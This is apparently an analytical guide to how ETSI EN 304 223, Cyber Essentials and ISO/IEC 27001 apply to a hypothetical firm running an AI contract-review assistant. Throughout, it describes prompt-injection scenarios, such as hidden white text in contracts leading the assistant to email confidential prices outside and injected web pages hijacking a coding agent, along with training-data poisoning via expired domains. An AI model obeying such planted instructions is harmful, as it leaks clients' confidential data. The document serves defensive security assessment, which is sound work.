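A more useful evaluation would use a fixed set of invented agreements with known answers, and some of the agreements would contain planted instructions. The firm would run each agreement several times, because a model can answer the same input differently, and compare the results with a pass mark set beforehand. It would keep the test set, the results, the date and the exact model version so that an assessor could repeat the test. It should test the complete assistant as well as the model, since a fault in the retrieval code could expose files even when the model works correctly.

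Cryptographic hashes help detect tampering after a model leaves its Developer. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file, and with a sound method, changing even one character of the file produces a different string. A Developer that releases model components has to publish their hashes. Anyone who downloads the weights can then recalculate their hash and compare it with the published one. A match shows that the file is the one the Developer hashed, but not that the model is safe, because a model trained on poisoned data also has a valid hash. The comparison is worthless if an intruder can replace the published hash along with the file, so the Developer should publish the hash somewhere that the intruder would have to attack separately.

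While the firm rents the model through an API, it receives no file to check, so it has to trust the supplier to run the advertised version. It would need this check if it downloaded an open-weight model (one whose weights the maker has published) to run on its four servers.

Hashes cannot detect data poisoning, so the standard also requires Developers to document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how the model uses it. ETSI recommends recording at least the source of each item, such as its web address, and when the Developer collected it. The drafters accept that a Developer is likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all, and the records make it possible to investigate then.

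Suppose researchers report that an attacker bought an expired domain in March and filled it with malicious text. A supplier that recorded its source only as "web pages" cannot tell whether its model was trained on that text. If it recorded each page's address and collection date, it can check whether it collected the domain's pages before or after the sale. An assessor could pick items at random from the training set and ask for their records. Even with complete records, the supplier may have to remove the affected pages and retrain the model. The collection date is recommended but not required, so a supplier could conform without recording it.

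### Changes, logs and deletion

A system prompt can change in seconds, and one new sentence may alter what the assistant does for every customer. ETSI recommends an audit log of such changes, but an earlier provision already requires Developers to keep an audit trail covering the operation and lifecycle management of prompts. It is therefore unclear whether a firm could conform without logging each change, and the cautious reading is that it could not.

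The firm could keep its prompt in the version-control system it uses for code, which records who changed what and when. But an intruder with access to the cloud control panel might edit the live prompt directly and leave no trace in that history. Good evidence would therefore include regular, automatic comparisons of the live prompt with the last approved version.

Changes to the model are harder to control, because the supplier makes them. ETSI recommends that Developers treat a major update as a new version of the model and repeat their security testing. It also suggests that they give System Operators early access and versioned APIs, so that a customer can keep using a named version while it tests the next. The firm has to tell its End-users before it updates the model. It will struggle to test an update or warn End-users about it if the supplier replaces the model without changing its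 name. An assessor could ask for the last three model changes and check that the firm had test results for each before it went live.

People can disagree about what counts as a "major" change. A supplier might call a change minor because it improves the average answer only slightly, even though it also makes the model more likely to follow instructions hidden in white text. The firm would do better to run its set of hostile contracts after every change, since an automatic test is easy to repeat.

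System Operators must log what the system and its users do, but analysing those logs is only recommended, so a firm that never reads them can still conform. This matters for prompt injection, where a run of failed tool calls may be the only warning. An assessor could test whether the firm monitors its logs by having the assistant attempt several emails to a blocked address and timing the firm's response. ETSI also recommends monitoring a model's internal states where this could help with security. The supplier could do this, but the firm can't because it sees only the text going in and coming out.

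At the end of a system's life, the Developer or System Operator has to involve the Data Custodians and securely delete the relevant data and configuration details. If the contract-review firm closed its assistant, it would have to delete more than the original contracts. The search index contains text from them, the logs may contain prompts and answers, backups may contain all of these, and the supplier may have kept copies of requests. A convincing deletion record would list each of these places, with the date and method of deletion, and include the supplier's confirmation. It would also cover logins, because anyone with the password could still send messages from an email account the assistant no longer uses.

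The deletion requirement applies only when an organisation decommissions a model or system, or transfers or shares ownership of a model or training data, so it does not cover customers who leave while the assistant continues to operate. A law firm that cancels its subscription therefore needs a deletion clause in its contract, in addition to any rights it has under data protection law. It should also make sure that nobody trains a model on its documents in the meantime, because deleting a file does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

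### Requirements that are hard to judge

Some provisions are easy to check. Developers and System Operators have to publish a policy on how outsiders can report security flaws, which anyone can look for on their websites. Other provisions contain words that competent assessors could interpret differently. Organisations have to identify "appropriate" measures to secure their models and data, and put "proportionate" protections around confidential weights. Developers have to provide security updates "where possible". A supplier could stop updating an old model because of the expense and still claim that updates were no longer possible.

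This flexibility is defensible because the same provisions apply to a company that trains a frontier model and to a small firm that rents one, and a fixed rule strict enough for the first would be far too strict for the second. Specific numbers would also go out of date quickly. However, a customer learns little from a bare claim of conformity. The contract-review firm can make its claim more informative by writing down in advance how it interprets the vague words, for instance that it will install an available security update within a set number of days. A customer can then disagree with the number or check whether the firm kept to it.

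Developers and System Operators have to ensure that AI systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks", with no qualification. Taken literally, this is a promise nobody could make for an assistant that reads hostile documents, because no known defence stops every prompt injection. The drafters acknowledge elsewhere that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls. A workable reading is that an attack may fool the model but must not lead to serious harm. An assessor can test this by planting instructions and watching what the assistant does.

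As part of a security assessment, Developers must test every system they release, and System Operators must test before deployment. The standard recommends independent security testers with relevant skills but does not require them, and it sets no minimum number or difficulty of attacks. A firm's own programmers could therefore try a handful of well-known injections, record that all of them failed, and argue that they had met both requirements. Customers who want more assurance can ask who did the testing, what they were allowed to attack, and whether they tried again after their first attempts failed.

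## What Cyber Essentials requires of an organisation that runs AI

EN 304 223 covers an AI system's whole life but leaves words such as "appropriate" open to interpretation. Cyber Essentials covers far less, but many of its requirements specify a number of days, characters or attempts. The NCSC designed the scheme's five controls to counter common, low-skill attacks from the internet, not an attacker who spends weeks studying one firm's product.

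The NCSC's *Requirements for IT Infrastructure v3.3* (2026) contains the current rules, which apply to assessment accounts created after 26 April 2026. Applicants with older accounts had six months to finish under the previous version, according to IASME's *Important Update* (2026), so a certificate issued that summer may be based on either version. IASME's *Cyber Essentials Self-Assessment Preparation Booklet* (2026) contains the questions that applicants answer.

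Neither the requirements nor the questions mention AI, and nor do IASME's announcements of the 2026 changes. Singapore's cyber security agency, CSA, has added AI to a scheme with the same name, but that scheme is separate. Applying the UK rules to chatbots, models and agents therefore means interpreting general wording, and certification bodies may differ. An applicant should first check the further guidance in IASME's online Knowledge Hub. It must also agree the scope with its certification body before the assessment begins, which is a good time to ask about AI.

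### The five controls and their thresholds

| Control | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Firewalls | Block unauthenticated inbound connections by default; approve and document every exception; keep firewall settings off the internet unless there is a documented need and extra protection |
| Secure configuration | Remove unused software and accounts; change default passwords; stop files from running automatically; lock devices |
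| Security update management | Use only licensed and supported software; turn on automatic updates where possible; install serious fixes within 14 days |
| User access control | Approve each account; give each user unique credentials and only the access the job needs; use multi-factor authentication on cloud services; keep administrator accounts separate |
| Malware protection | Run anti-malware software, or allow only approved and signed applications to run |

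The 14-day limit applies to an update if the vendor describes the flaw as critical or high risk, if the flaw has a CVSS v3 base score of 7 or above, or if the vendor gives no severity. CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10, based on how easily an attacker could exploit it and how much harm would follow. If the maker of the contract-review firm's database releases a fix on 1 March for a flaw scored 7.5, the firm has until 15 March to install it. A fix for a flaw that scores 5 and that the vendor calls moderate can wait longer, though the NCSC strongly recommends installing every update within 14 days. When a vendor bundles several fixes into one update, the deadline applies to the whole update if even one of the flaws is serious.

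A password must have at least 12 characters, or at least eight if the system automatically blocks common passwords or the user also goes through multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone app. The organisation may not set a maximum length, and the NCSC advises against forcing users to change passwords regularly or include a mixture of symbols. A PIN that only unlocks a device needs at least six characters.

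To stop attackers from guessing passwords, the organisation can use MFA, lock an account after no more than 10 failed attempts, or limit attempts to 10 in five minutes. That limit still allows 2,880 guesses a day, enough to guess a very common password but not a random 12-character one.

Cyber Essentials requires MFA for cloud services. A passkey that meets the FIDO2 standard counts as MFA by itself, because the user has to unlock it. Administrators need a separate account for administrative work. They must not use it to read email or browse the web, because malware in an attachment typically gets the privileges of the account that opened it.

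Cyber Essentials does not require backups. The NCSC highly recommends them, but the contract-review firm could be certified without being able to restore any customer's contracts.

### Automatic failures since April 2026

The five controls did not change in 2026, but an applicant now fails outright if it cannot confirm that it installs every serious update within 14 days. One question covers operating systems and the firmware of routers and firewalls, and another covers applications. Under the previous questions, an assessor would usually record a late update as an issue to fix, according to *Cyber Essentials changes 2026*, a guide from the IT provider ramsac.

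An applicant also fails automatically if a cloud service offers MFA, even as a paid extra, and any user or administrator doesn't use it. If the service has no MFA of its own but can use the login of another service, such as Microsoft 365, the applicant has to set up that link. Harman Singh, an assessor at the security company Cyphere, considers missing MFA the automatic failure that catches most organisations, because nobody notices the many small online tools until someone has to list them. This is one assessor's experience, but AI tools fit his description well. If a programmer at the contract-review firm had signed up for a code-writing assistant with a work email address and only a password, that account could make the whole application fail.

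IASME also clarified that the certificate describes the organisation only on the date of issue. The board member who signs the declaration now acknowledges that the organisation is responsible for keeping to the controls until the certificate expires.

### Which machines and services are in scope

An applicant can certify its whole organisation or a sub-set whose network a firewall or VLAN (a virtual network that keeps its traffic apart from other traffic on the same equipment) separates from the rest. The applicant must justify any exclusion to its assessor, and every scope must include the devices that staff use. A partial certificate directs readers to an online description of what it covers, but the list of excluded networks stays private.

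Within the chosen scope, the requirements apply to devices and software that accept connections from the internet, make connections to it, or control traffic between it and other devices. Earlier versions qualified these connections with the words "untrusted" and "user-initiated". Now that "user-initiated" has been removed, the requirements clearly cover a server whose AI agent contacts outside services without a user starting the connection.

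An organisation cannot exclude cloud services from scope. IASME's *Upcoming Changes to the Cyber Essentials scheme* (2025) explains that version 3.3 is the first to define them, because applicants had been unsure whether some features and tools counted. A cloud service is an on-demand, scalable service that runs on shared infrastructure and is accessible via the internet. It stores or processes data for the organisation, which reaches it through an account that may use credentials the organisation issued or a business email address.

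The applicant is responsible for all five controls on every cloud service, but the provider can carry out some of them. The usual division of work depends on whether the applicant rents servers (infrastructure as a service), a platform for running its own applications (platform as a service), or finished software (software as a service).

| Control | Rented servers | Rented platform | Rented software |
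|---|---|---|---|
| Firewalls | Both | Provider, sometimes applicant too | Provider |
| Secure configuration | Both | Both | Both |
| Security update management | Both | Both | Provider |
| User access control | Applicant | Applicant | Applicant |
| Malware protection | Both | Provider, sometimes applicant too | Provider |

Where the provider carries out a control, the applicant must ensure that the provider has committed to it in a contract or in a document the contract refers to. The applicant is always responsible for user access control, because only the applicant knows who works there and what they need.

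### The laptops and servers of the contract-review firm

All 60 laptops are in scope, including those that staff use at home. Employees' own phones are in scope if used for work email, but not if used only for calls, texts and MFA codes. The NCSC counts browser extensions as software, so an extension that summarises web pages with AI needs a vendor that supports it, and the 14-day rule applies to its updates.

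The firm also has to turn off software and cloud features it does not need. This could apply to AI added to products the firm already uses. *AI Insights*, government guidance updated in March 2026, describes AI agents as increasingly embedded in everyday software. If an update to the firm's office suite adds an assistant that can read every mailbox, and nobody needs it, this rule appears to require the firm to disable it.

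The four virtual servers are rented infrastructure, so the firm has to list them with their operating systems and keep them up to date. It cannot certify only its office and leave out the servers that run its product. But IASME tells applicants to leave development and testing networks out of scope if a firewall or VLAN separates them from everything else. Security groups, the access rules that many cloud customers use to keep their servers apart, do not count as separation. A test server separated from the live assistant only by a security group would therefore remain in scope.

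Commercial and open-source software on the servers is in scope too, including the web server, the database, the language interpreter and the libraries that the firm's code calls. Open-source software is acceptable if the firm complies with the licence, but it must also be "supported", which means that a vendor has committed to provide regular fixes and has given the date on which it will stop. Many open-source libraries come from volunteers who have promised neither. The vendor need not be the original author, so another company could provide this support, but there may be no such company for a small retrieval library. An assessor who applied the definition literally would make the firm remove a library without such a vendor, even if its volunteers fixed every flaw within a day.

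### The firm's own code

The most important exclusion for an AI company is "bespoke and custom components of web applications". Customers use the contract assistant through a web page, and the firm wrote the retrieval and prompt code behind it, so the exclusion appears to cover that code and presumably the system prompt. The same passage puts "publicly available commercial web applications" in scope. The assistant could be described that way, since the firm sells it to anyone who pays, but the NCSC contrasts these applications with ones developed in-house, and the firm developed the assistant itself.

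Cyber Essentials covers only part of an AI product. If a library that reads PDF files has a critical flaw, the firm has 14 days to update it, but none of the assessment questions would detect a mistake in the firm's own code that sends one customer's documents to another.

This is sensible because a flaw in commercial software usually comes with an announcement, a score and a fix, so an assessor can check whether the firm installed the fix in time, whereas a flaw in code that only one firm uses has none of these until somebody finds it. The NCSC considers robust development and testing the best way to deal with such flaws, and refers applicants to the government's Software Security Code of Practice. Cyphere points out that the Code of Practice is guidance, and an applicant doesn't have to follow it to pass.

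For an AI product, however, the exclusion leaves out the defences as well as the flaws. The contract-review firm would write its own code to check who may receive an email, run a search with the lawyer's permissions, or keep a hostile draft away from the model that plans the work. A competitor that gave a single model unrestricted access to search and email would get the same certificate if it managed its laptops, servers and accounts equally well.

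### The rented model and the email tool

The rented model appears to meet every part of the definition of a cloud service. The supplier provides it on demand over the internet, typically from machines that many customers share. The firm opened its account with a business email address, and the model processes contracts for it. A hosted chatbot that the firm provides for its staff meets the definition in the same way. The firm would have to list both services, turn on MFA for everyone who signs in, and check that the supplier has committed to the controls it carries out.

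None of these controls concerns how the model behaves. "Secure configuration" of the supplier's service would require the firm to disable unused accounts and features, but not to find out how well the model resists injected instructions.

The firm's code sends an API key, a long secret string, with each request so that the supplier knows whom to bill. The MFA rule appears to apply to people who sign in to the supplier's website and not to the key, because the NCSC defines MFA as a way of authenticating "a user" and a program cannot approve a prompt on a phone. Anyone who copied the key could then use the model at the firm's expense without going through MFA. The firm needs a process for promptly changing passwords that may have been exposed, and it would be prudent to extend that process to keys. No assessment question covers where the firm stores its keys or how often it replaces them.

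The customers' contracts are in cloud storage that the firm rents, so the account that controls the storage is in scope. The page where lawyers sign in is also covered, although the code behind it is not. IASME asks applicants how they authenticate users of the online services they sell, and how they protect those services from password guessing. The listed options include a 12-character password without MFA, so the contract-review firm could pass with weaker protection on its customers' logins than on its own staff's.

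A customer that applies for its own Cyber Essentials certification would have to treat the assistant as one of its cloud services. If the contract-review firm offers MFA on the assistant, the customer must turn it on for all its lawyers or fail automatically.

The email tool depends on an email service, which is also a cloud service, so its accounts need the same protection. The requirements do not limit whom a program may email once it has signed in. The firewall rules cover incoming connections, and anti-malware software looks for malicious programs. Neither would stop the assistant from following a hidden instruction in a supplier's draft, so the firm could lose the documents even if it met every requirement.

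### Chatbots that nobody approved

Staff also use AI tools that their employer has not approved, which security specialists call shadow AI. *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* (Mascellino, 2026) reports an NCSC warning that these tools can expose company data. ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'* cites Microsoft research in which 71% of UK employees had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work. Microsoft has an interest in the figure because it sells AI tools to employers, but even at half that rate, about 20 people at the contract-review firm would have used unapproved tools.

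Whether these tools are in scope seems to depend partly on the email address used to sign up. If an employee signs up for a free chatbot with her work address and pastes in a customer's contract for a summary, the chatbot is processing data for the firm through a business account. It therefore appears to be a cloud service that the firm should have listed and protected with MFA. If she uses her personal address instead, the answer is less clear. Under the definition, the account "may be" a business one, which leaves room for other kinds, but an assessor could reasonably conclude that the firm has no account with that service. The firm also has less control over a personal account, because it cannot close the account or delete the contract when she leaves.

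A verified self-assessment is also unlikely to uncover a chatbot that the firm does not know about, because the applicant lists its own cloud services and the assessor marks that list. A chatbot in a web browser needs no installation, so allowing only approved applications to run on laptops would not stop it. The firm could check its network records and expense claims for AI services before it completes the assessment. It could also pay for a company chatbot that staff reach through their normal work login, which would bring the use into scope and give it MFA.

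### An agent that works under an employee's account

Many agents have no login of their own. A programmer at the firm might start a coding agent on her laptop, where it can read her files, run commands and use the websites she is already signed in to. Because she completed MFA that morning, the agent can use those sites without completing it again.

The NCSC wants user accounts "assigned to authorised individuals only", and IASME tells applicants that accounts must not be shared. Although the agent chooses its own steps, it is more naturally seen as software the programmer runs, like a script or a browser, than as a second user of her account. The wording on accounts is written as if every user were a person, and a strict rule against software acting for its user would also prohibit ordinary email programs. On this reading, the agent must be supported and up to date, but using it under her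 account breaks no rule.

Least privilege then gives limited protection. The firm has to restrict the programmer's access to what her job requires, which may be all of the source code and several customers' test files. The agent gets the same access, even for a task that needs only one folder. If it reads a web page with injected instructions, it can misuse anything she can access.

The rules are clearer for administrator accounts. Administrators may not use them to browse the web or read email. Suppose the programmer signs in to the cloud control panel as an administrator and lets the agent update the servers, and the agent looks up an error message on the web. The ban presumably still applies when software does the browsing, so the firm should assume that this agent breaks the rule. The firm could instead have an agent without special privileges read the web and propose a change, which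 a person would check before making it.

Giving each agent its own account would make its actions easier to restrict and trace. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) lists this as part of the interim guidance on agents that the NCSC issued in August 2026, along with isolating the agent and being able to shut it off. The guidance also warns against relying on a model's built-in safety features. It is separate from Cyber Essentials, and following it could make certification harder. If the agent has an ordinary user account on a cloud service, the firm fails unless it can confirm that every user of that service has MFA.

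Acceptable second factors include a managed company device, so an agent that could sign in only from one managed server might satisfy the MFA requirement. The firm could instead use the identities that many cloud providers offer for programs, if its assessor agrees that these are not users. It should settle this with the certification body beforehand, since a wrong answer to the MFA question fails the whole application.

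### Open model weights on a company server

The contract-review firm might stop using an AI supplier's cloud service and instead download an open-weight model to run on its own servers. The model would then be a very large file on an in-scope machine, and the question is whether that file counts as software.

If the model counts as software, it must be licensed and supported. An open licence would meet the first requirement, but the second is a problem for the firm. Software is supported if its vendor regularly provides vulnerability fixes and has announced when they will end. Publishers of open weights often move on to the next model and do not usually issue fixes for the old one, and a tendency to obey hidden text does not normally get a CVSS score. The firm would have to remove the unsupported model or move it to a sub-set with no traffic to or from the internet, which would be awkward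 for a product that customers use online.

The wording better fits the reading that model weights are not software. The NCSC's definition of software lists operating systems, applications, extensions, interpreters, scripts, libraries and firmware. Weights are numbers that another program reads, so they are more like the contents of a database than anything on that list. The list begins with "includes", so it may be incomplete, but a requirement for regular vulnerability fixes makes little sense for a file whose faults nobody can correct one at a time. A successor model would not look much like a security update either. IASME does not require applicants to install updates that only add features, and a firm that replaced its model within 14 days of every release would have little time to test it on hostile contracts. If the firm had tuned the weights on its own data, it could also argue that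 they were a custom component and therefore out of scope.

On this reading, the firm can keep an old model indefinitely, however easily an attacker can manipulate it, and a poisoned model would not affect the assessment result. The program that loads the weights and answers requests is in scope either way, because it is ordinary software with known flaws, published severity scores and fixes that the firm must install on time. The malware rules can also matter, because some file formats for weights can contain code that runs when the file is opened. Anti-malware software might catch such code, but it would not detect data poisoning.

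## How a Cyber Essentials Plus audit is carried out

For basic Cyber Essentials, an organisation answers a questionnaire about its own machines. Cyber Essentials Plus has the same technical requirements, but an assessor tests the five controls on a sample of those machines.

### The parties and the timetable

The NCSC owns the scheme and decides on changes to it. IASME, its only delivery partner since April 2020, sets the method for choosing a sample, approves the scanning tools and supplies the test files. The assessors work for certification bodies, of which there are more than 400, according to the NCSC's *Cyber Essentials Supply Chain Playbook*. Under IASME's *Certification Services Requirements*, a body that carries out Plus audits must hold a Plus certificate issued by a different body.

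An applicant must first pass the verified self-assessment. It then has 90 days to complete the Plus audit, including up to 30 days to fix whatever the assessor finds. If the contract-review firm passed its self-assessment on 1 September, the audit would have to end by 30 November, and testing would need to begin by 31 October to leave the full 30 days for fixes. IASME allows extensions only in extreme circumstances, which do not include Christmas, according to its assessor form (IASME, 2025). A firm that runs out of time has to start again with a new self-assessment. Under IASME's *Terms and Conditions*, a certificate is valid for 12 months from the date of issue.

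The tests come from the NCSC's *Cyber Essentials Plus Test Specification v3.2*, published in April 2025, which still seems to be current. *The Cyber Essentials Scheme's 2026 Update*, from the certification body GRC Solutions, said a newer version was coming soon. *Cyber Essentials Plus* (2026), from Jisc, which provides technology services to UK universities and colleges, mentioned an "updated" specification that would take effect that April. But Cyphere's *Cyber Essentials Plus Requirements*, updated in September 2026, still describes v3.2. Philpott and Reece's *Schedule 14* (2020), the contract schedule that binds certification bodies, also describes v3.2 and was last revised in April 2025. IASME seems to have added the 2026 changes through its own assessment rules and left the NCSC's five tests unchanged.

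### Scope and sample

Before testing, the assessor needs the applicant's written permission and must check that the audit's scope matches that of the basic certificate. Since v3.2, the assessor has also had to verify by technical means that this scope matches the real networks and systems. For the contract-review firm, the assessor could compare its list of four servers with the servers in its cloud account. If a programmer had set up a fifth server and forgotten it, testing could not start until the firm had resolved the mismatch.

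The assessor, not the applicant, then chooses which devices to test. The NCSC asks for a representative sample and leaves the calculation to IASME. The sample depends on the number of devices in each "build", meaning each combination of operating system version and edition, according to *Cyber Essentials Plus Sample-Size Rules, Explained from the Assessor's Side*, an account of IASME's method by the certification body Net Sec Group.

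| Minimum sample | Size of the build |
|---|---|
| 1 device | 1 device |
| 2 devices | 2 to 5 devices |
| 3 devices | 6 to 19 devices |
| 4 devices | 20 to 60 devices |
| 5 devices | 61 devices or more |

The assessor tests every server, including rented ones, rather than a sample. If the firm's 60 laptops all run the same build of Windows, the assessor tests four laptops and all four servers. Phones that receive work email would add a few more devices. If 40 of the laptops ran the latest Windows release and 20 ran the previous one, the firm would have two builds, and the assessor would test eight laptops.

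Some certification bodies test larger samples. Cybertec Security's *Vulnerability scanning for assessments* gives the usual sample as around 20% of each type of system, which would be 12 of the firm's laptops.

### What a sample can miss

Suppose that six of the 60 laptops lack an important update. The assessor misses the problem if all four sampled laptops come from the other 54. For N laptops of which k are unpatched, the chance that a random sample of n contains none of the unpatched ones is C(N − k, n) / C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For the firm, this gives:

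```
C(54, 4) / C(60, 4) = 316,251 / 487,635 ≈ 0.65
```

The assessor would therefore miss the problem about 65% of the time. The next table gives this chance for other numbers of unpatched laptops and other sample sizes.

| Unpatched laptops out of 60 | Sample of 4 | Sample of 5 | Sample of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 92% | 80% |
| 6 | 65% | 58% | 25% |
| 15 | 31% | 22% | 2% |
| 30 | 6% | 3% | under 0.1% |

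A small sample will usually reveal widespread neglect but often miss isolated lapses. This matters less if one system updates all the laptops, because a fault in that system will usually affect most of them. But a laptop left in a drawer for two months can still miss its updates, and an attacker may need only one unpatched laptop. The assessor would have to test 23 laptops to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of six unpatched ones.

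The calculation also assumes that the firm treats the sampled laptops like the rest. According to IT Governance's *General information about the scheme*, the assessor may choose the sample at most 72 hours before the test. This limits cheating but does not prevent it. A firm that learned on Monday which four laptops the assessor would test on Thursday could update only those.

Honest preparation also makes the audit result less typical of an organisation's security during the rest of the year. In GRC Solutions' *Top tips to achieve Cyber Essentials certification from our cyber security assessor*, an assessor describes scanning customers' machines every day until the audit so that customers can fix problems beforehand. This improves their security, but a clean audit scan then shows little about how promptly they install updates without help.

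### The five tests

| Test | What the assessor does | What counts as a fail |
|---|---|---|
| Remote vulnerability scan | Scans every internet address the applicant uses, including those of rented servers | A flaw scored 7 or above, or a service exposed without authentication or protection against password guessing |
| Authenticated patch scan | Runs a scanner with login access on each sampled device and server | A serious flaw for which the vendor released a fix more than 14 days ago |
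| Malware protection | Sends test files by email and asks the user to download others from a website | The user can open a malware file, or a program runs without a prompt |
| Multi-factor authentication | Watches a standard user and an administrator sign in to each cloud service in a fresh browser session | Either gets in without a second factor |
| Account separation | Watches a standard user try to run an administrator's process | The process runs without asking for a separate login |

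The remote scan simulates an opportunistic attacker on the internet who uses what the NCSC calls "typical low-skill methods". A tool contacts each address, identifies the services that respond, and compares them with published lists of flaws. Cyphere points out that some sellers call this a penetration test, although nobody tries to exploit what the scanner finds or to combine small weaknesses into a break-in.

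The patch scan can detect much more because the scanner logs in and reads the versions of the installed software. A flaw counts against the applicant only if the vendor has provided a fix, which may be a changed setting instead of an update. An applicant can therefore pass while running software with a flaw scored 9.8, if no fix exists or the fix is less than 14 days old. This is fair to the applicant, which cannot install a fix that does not exist, but its customers are exposed until the flaw is fixed.

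For the malware test, the assessor first sends a plain email to confirm that messages arrive, then one email for each test file. Some of the files are inert samples that most anti-malware products recognise, and the laptop has to block them. Others are harmless programs, for which a warning is enough. The assessor repeats the test with downloads from the certification body's website. Some anti-malware products don't recognise the samples because they detect suspicious behaviour instead of known files, so the assessor checks the logs to confirm that these products are working. If a device permits only approved applications, the assessor checks that an unsigned program will not run. IASME exempts servers that have no interactive desktop, which probably includes all four of the firm's servers.

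The MFA test uses a fresh browser session because a browser that remembers an earlier login might not ask for the second factor. When several services share one login, the assessor tests it once. If the contract-review firm's staff log in to their email, source code and AI supplier's website through Microsoft 365, one check for each type of user covers all three. The assessor works from the cloud services that the firm declared, so this test will probably also miss any chatbot the firm does not know about.

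Few people take part in the MFA test. The assessor watches the users of the sampled laptops sign in, and adds others if needed so that each service is tested with both a standard user and an administrator. If one of the 60 employees had an account without MFA, a sample of four would have a 1 in 15 chance of including that person.

The last test checks that people do their daily work without administrator rights. Working without these rights limits what malware, or a hijacked coding agent, could do to the laptop itself. The test does not measure how much confidential material the account can read.

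### Passing, failing and the report

One failed sub-test fails its test case, and one failed test case fails the whole assessment. The assessor still finishes the remaining tests so that the applicant gets a full list of problems.

The NCSC permits one exception, at IASME's discretion. An applicant may still pass if the assessor found only marginal deviations in less than 5% of the tests performed, and nothing suggests a wider failure of its security processes. One failure in 20 tests is exactly 5%, so the exception requires at least 21 tests. The specification does not state whether, for example, ten test files sent to one laptop count as one test or ten, so a small firm's eligibility could depend on how IASME counts them.

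In practice, most applicants that fail a test can fix the problem and have the assessor retest it within the 30 days. The assessor then writes a report in IASME's format. It may include advisory notes, which recommend improvements without affecting the result. A lead assessor, who holds one of the qualifications on IASME's list, must agree with the findings.

IASME also checks assessors' work by auditing about 2% of Cyber Essentials and Cyber Essentials Plus assessments. This figure comes from its rules for these checks (Philpott, McKenzie and Reeves, 2020), which it last revised in March 2026. If an audit shows that an assessor may have wrongly passed a firm, IASME examines two of that assessor's earlier assessments.

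### Retests since April 2026

Since April 2026, an assessor who finds missing updates has had to retest the original sample and also test a new random one. The change followed IASME audits which found that some organisations had installed the updates only on the sampled devices, passed the retest and left the rest of their machines vulnerable. Net Sec Group's *The Cyber Essentials Plus Second-Sample Rule* explains that the new sample is the same size as the first and excludes its devices, and that only missing updates trigger it, not a failed MFA or malware test.

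The applicant has 30 days to install the missing updates on every machine in scope, and the assessor must also test the second sample within the same period. The assessor names the new devices no more than 72 hours, or three working days, before testing them.

IASME warned in February 2026 that applicants who failed a second time would lose their basic certificate as well. Jisc and Cyphere describe narrower rules. If the second sample lacks the same updates as the first, the applicant fails Plus and IASME revokes its basic certificate. If the assessor finds only different updates missing, the applicant can still pass, with an advisory note to install them. A senior manager at IASME must approve each revocation, and the certificate then disappears from the public search page.

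The new rule works best against firms that neglect most of their machines, because the second sample, like the first, can easily miss unpatched machines when there are few of them. Suppose the first sample included one of the firm's six unpatched laptops and the firm updated only that one. Five unpatched laptops would remain among the 56 the assessor had not tested, and a new sample of four would miss them all 68% of the time. If half of the laptops had been unpatched and the first sample had included two of them, updating only those two would go undetected just 6% of the time.

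An applicant can also refuse the second sample. It then fails Plus but keeps its basic certificate, so a firm that knows it has updated only the sampled laptops is better off refusing the test than taking it. IASME can revoke a certificate obtained through inaccurate answers, but only if it can prove the answers were inaccurate, which is harder without access to the other machines.

Applicants must now finalise their self-assessment answers before Plus testing begins, so they can no longer change them to match what the assessor finds. For example, if the assessor discovers during the MFA test that an applicant left a cloud service off its list, the applicant cannot simply add it. Under IASME's *Terms and Conditions*, an applicant can also lose its basic certificate because of an error found this way.

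### The contract-review firm's audit

Suppose the firm passes its self-assessment on 1 September and books its Plus audit for 15 October. On 25 September, the maker of its web server software releases a fix for a flaw scored 9.8. The firm should install the fix by 9 October, but the programmer who looks after the servers is on holiday.

On the day of the audit, the four sampled laptops pass all their tests, and staff receive an MFA prompt for every cloud service. The patch scan then finds the same flaw on all four servers, and the fix for it was released 20 days ago. The remote scan may also find the flaw, since the web server accepts connections from the internet. The firm has failed, even though its self-assessment answers were true when it gave them. The exception for marginal deviations is unlikely to help, because the flaw is near the top of the severity scale and affects every server.

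The firm now has until 14 November to update the servers and check that no other machine in scope lacks the same fix. It also has to keep installing new updates, because the 14-day limit still applies during the retest period, as Cybertec Security warns its customers. A fix released on 5 October was ten days old at the audit and did not count against the firm, but it becomes overdue after 19 October. In early November, the assessor scans the original laptops and all the servers again, along with four other laptops. If the updates are in place, the firm gets its Plus certificate.

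Now suppose that the assistant also has the naive design described earlier, so that hidden text in a supplier's draft can make it email confidential prices to an outside address. None of the five tests would detect this weakness:

- The remote scanner examines the web server behind the assistant's sign-in page, but it does not upload a contract or ask the assistant a question.
- The patch scanner looks for missing vendor fixes, and no vendor issues fixes for code that the firm wrote itself.
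- The malware files go to employees' laptops. A contract with white text in it contains no malware, so an anti-malware product would have no reason to block it even if the assessor sent one.
- The MFA test concerns people signing in. The attacker never signs in, and the lawyer who uploads the draft may have used a second factor correctly.
- The account separation test would not help because the assistant needs no administrator rights to send an email.

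An assessor who happened to notice the weakness could mention it in an advisory note, but the firm would still pass.

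## How ISO/IEC 27001:2022 turns AI risks into controls

ISO/IEC 27001:2022 requires an organisation to identify the risks to its information, decide what to do about each one, and keep checking whether those decisions work. Unlike Cyber Essentials, it does not prescribe a fixed set of safeguards. The certificate therefore covers how the firm manages risk, and the process addresses hostile contracts only if the firm identifies them as a risk.

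The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Security, Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection* (2023) adopts ISO/IEC 27001:2022 unchanged. The standard's requirements, in clauses 4 to 10, apply to organisations of any type or size. An organisation that claims conformity must meet all of them, but it may omit individual controls if it can justify doing so.

### What clauses 4 to 10 produce

| Clause | What the organisation produces | Example at the contract-review firm |
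|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | A written scope that reflects its circumstances and its customers' requirements | A scope that includes running the assistant and notes its dependence on the model supplier |
| 5. Leadership | A security policy and assigned responsibilities | A policy approved by the directors, and a named person who reports to them on security |
| 6. Planning | A risk assessment, a risk treatment plan, a Statement of Applicability and security objectives | An entry for hidden instructions in contracts |
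| 7. Support | Competent and informed staff, and controlled documents | A record of which programmers have had training on prompt injection |
| 8. Operation | Evidence that staff carried out the plans | A new risk assessment before the assistant gains a calendar tool |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Measurements, internal audits and management reviews | A monthly count of emails that the firm's code blocked |
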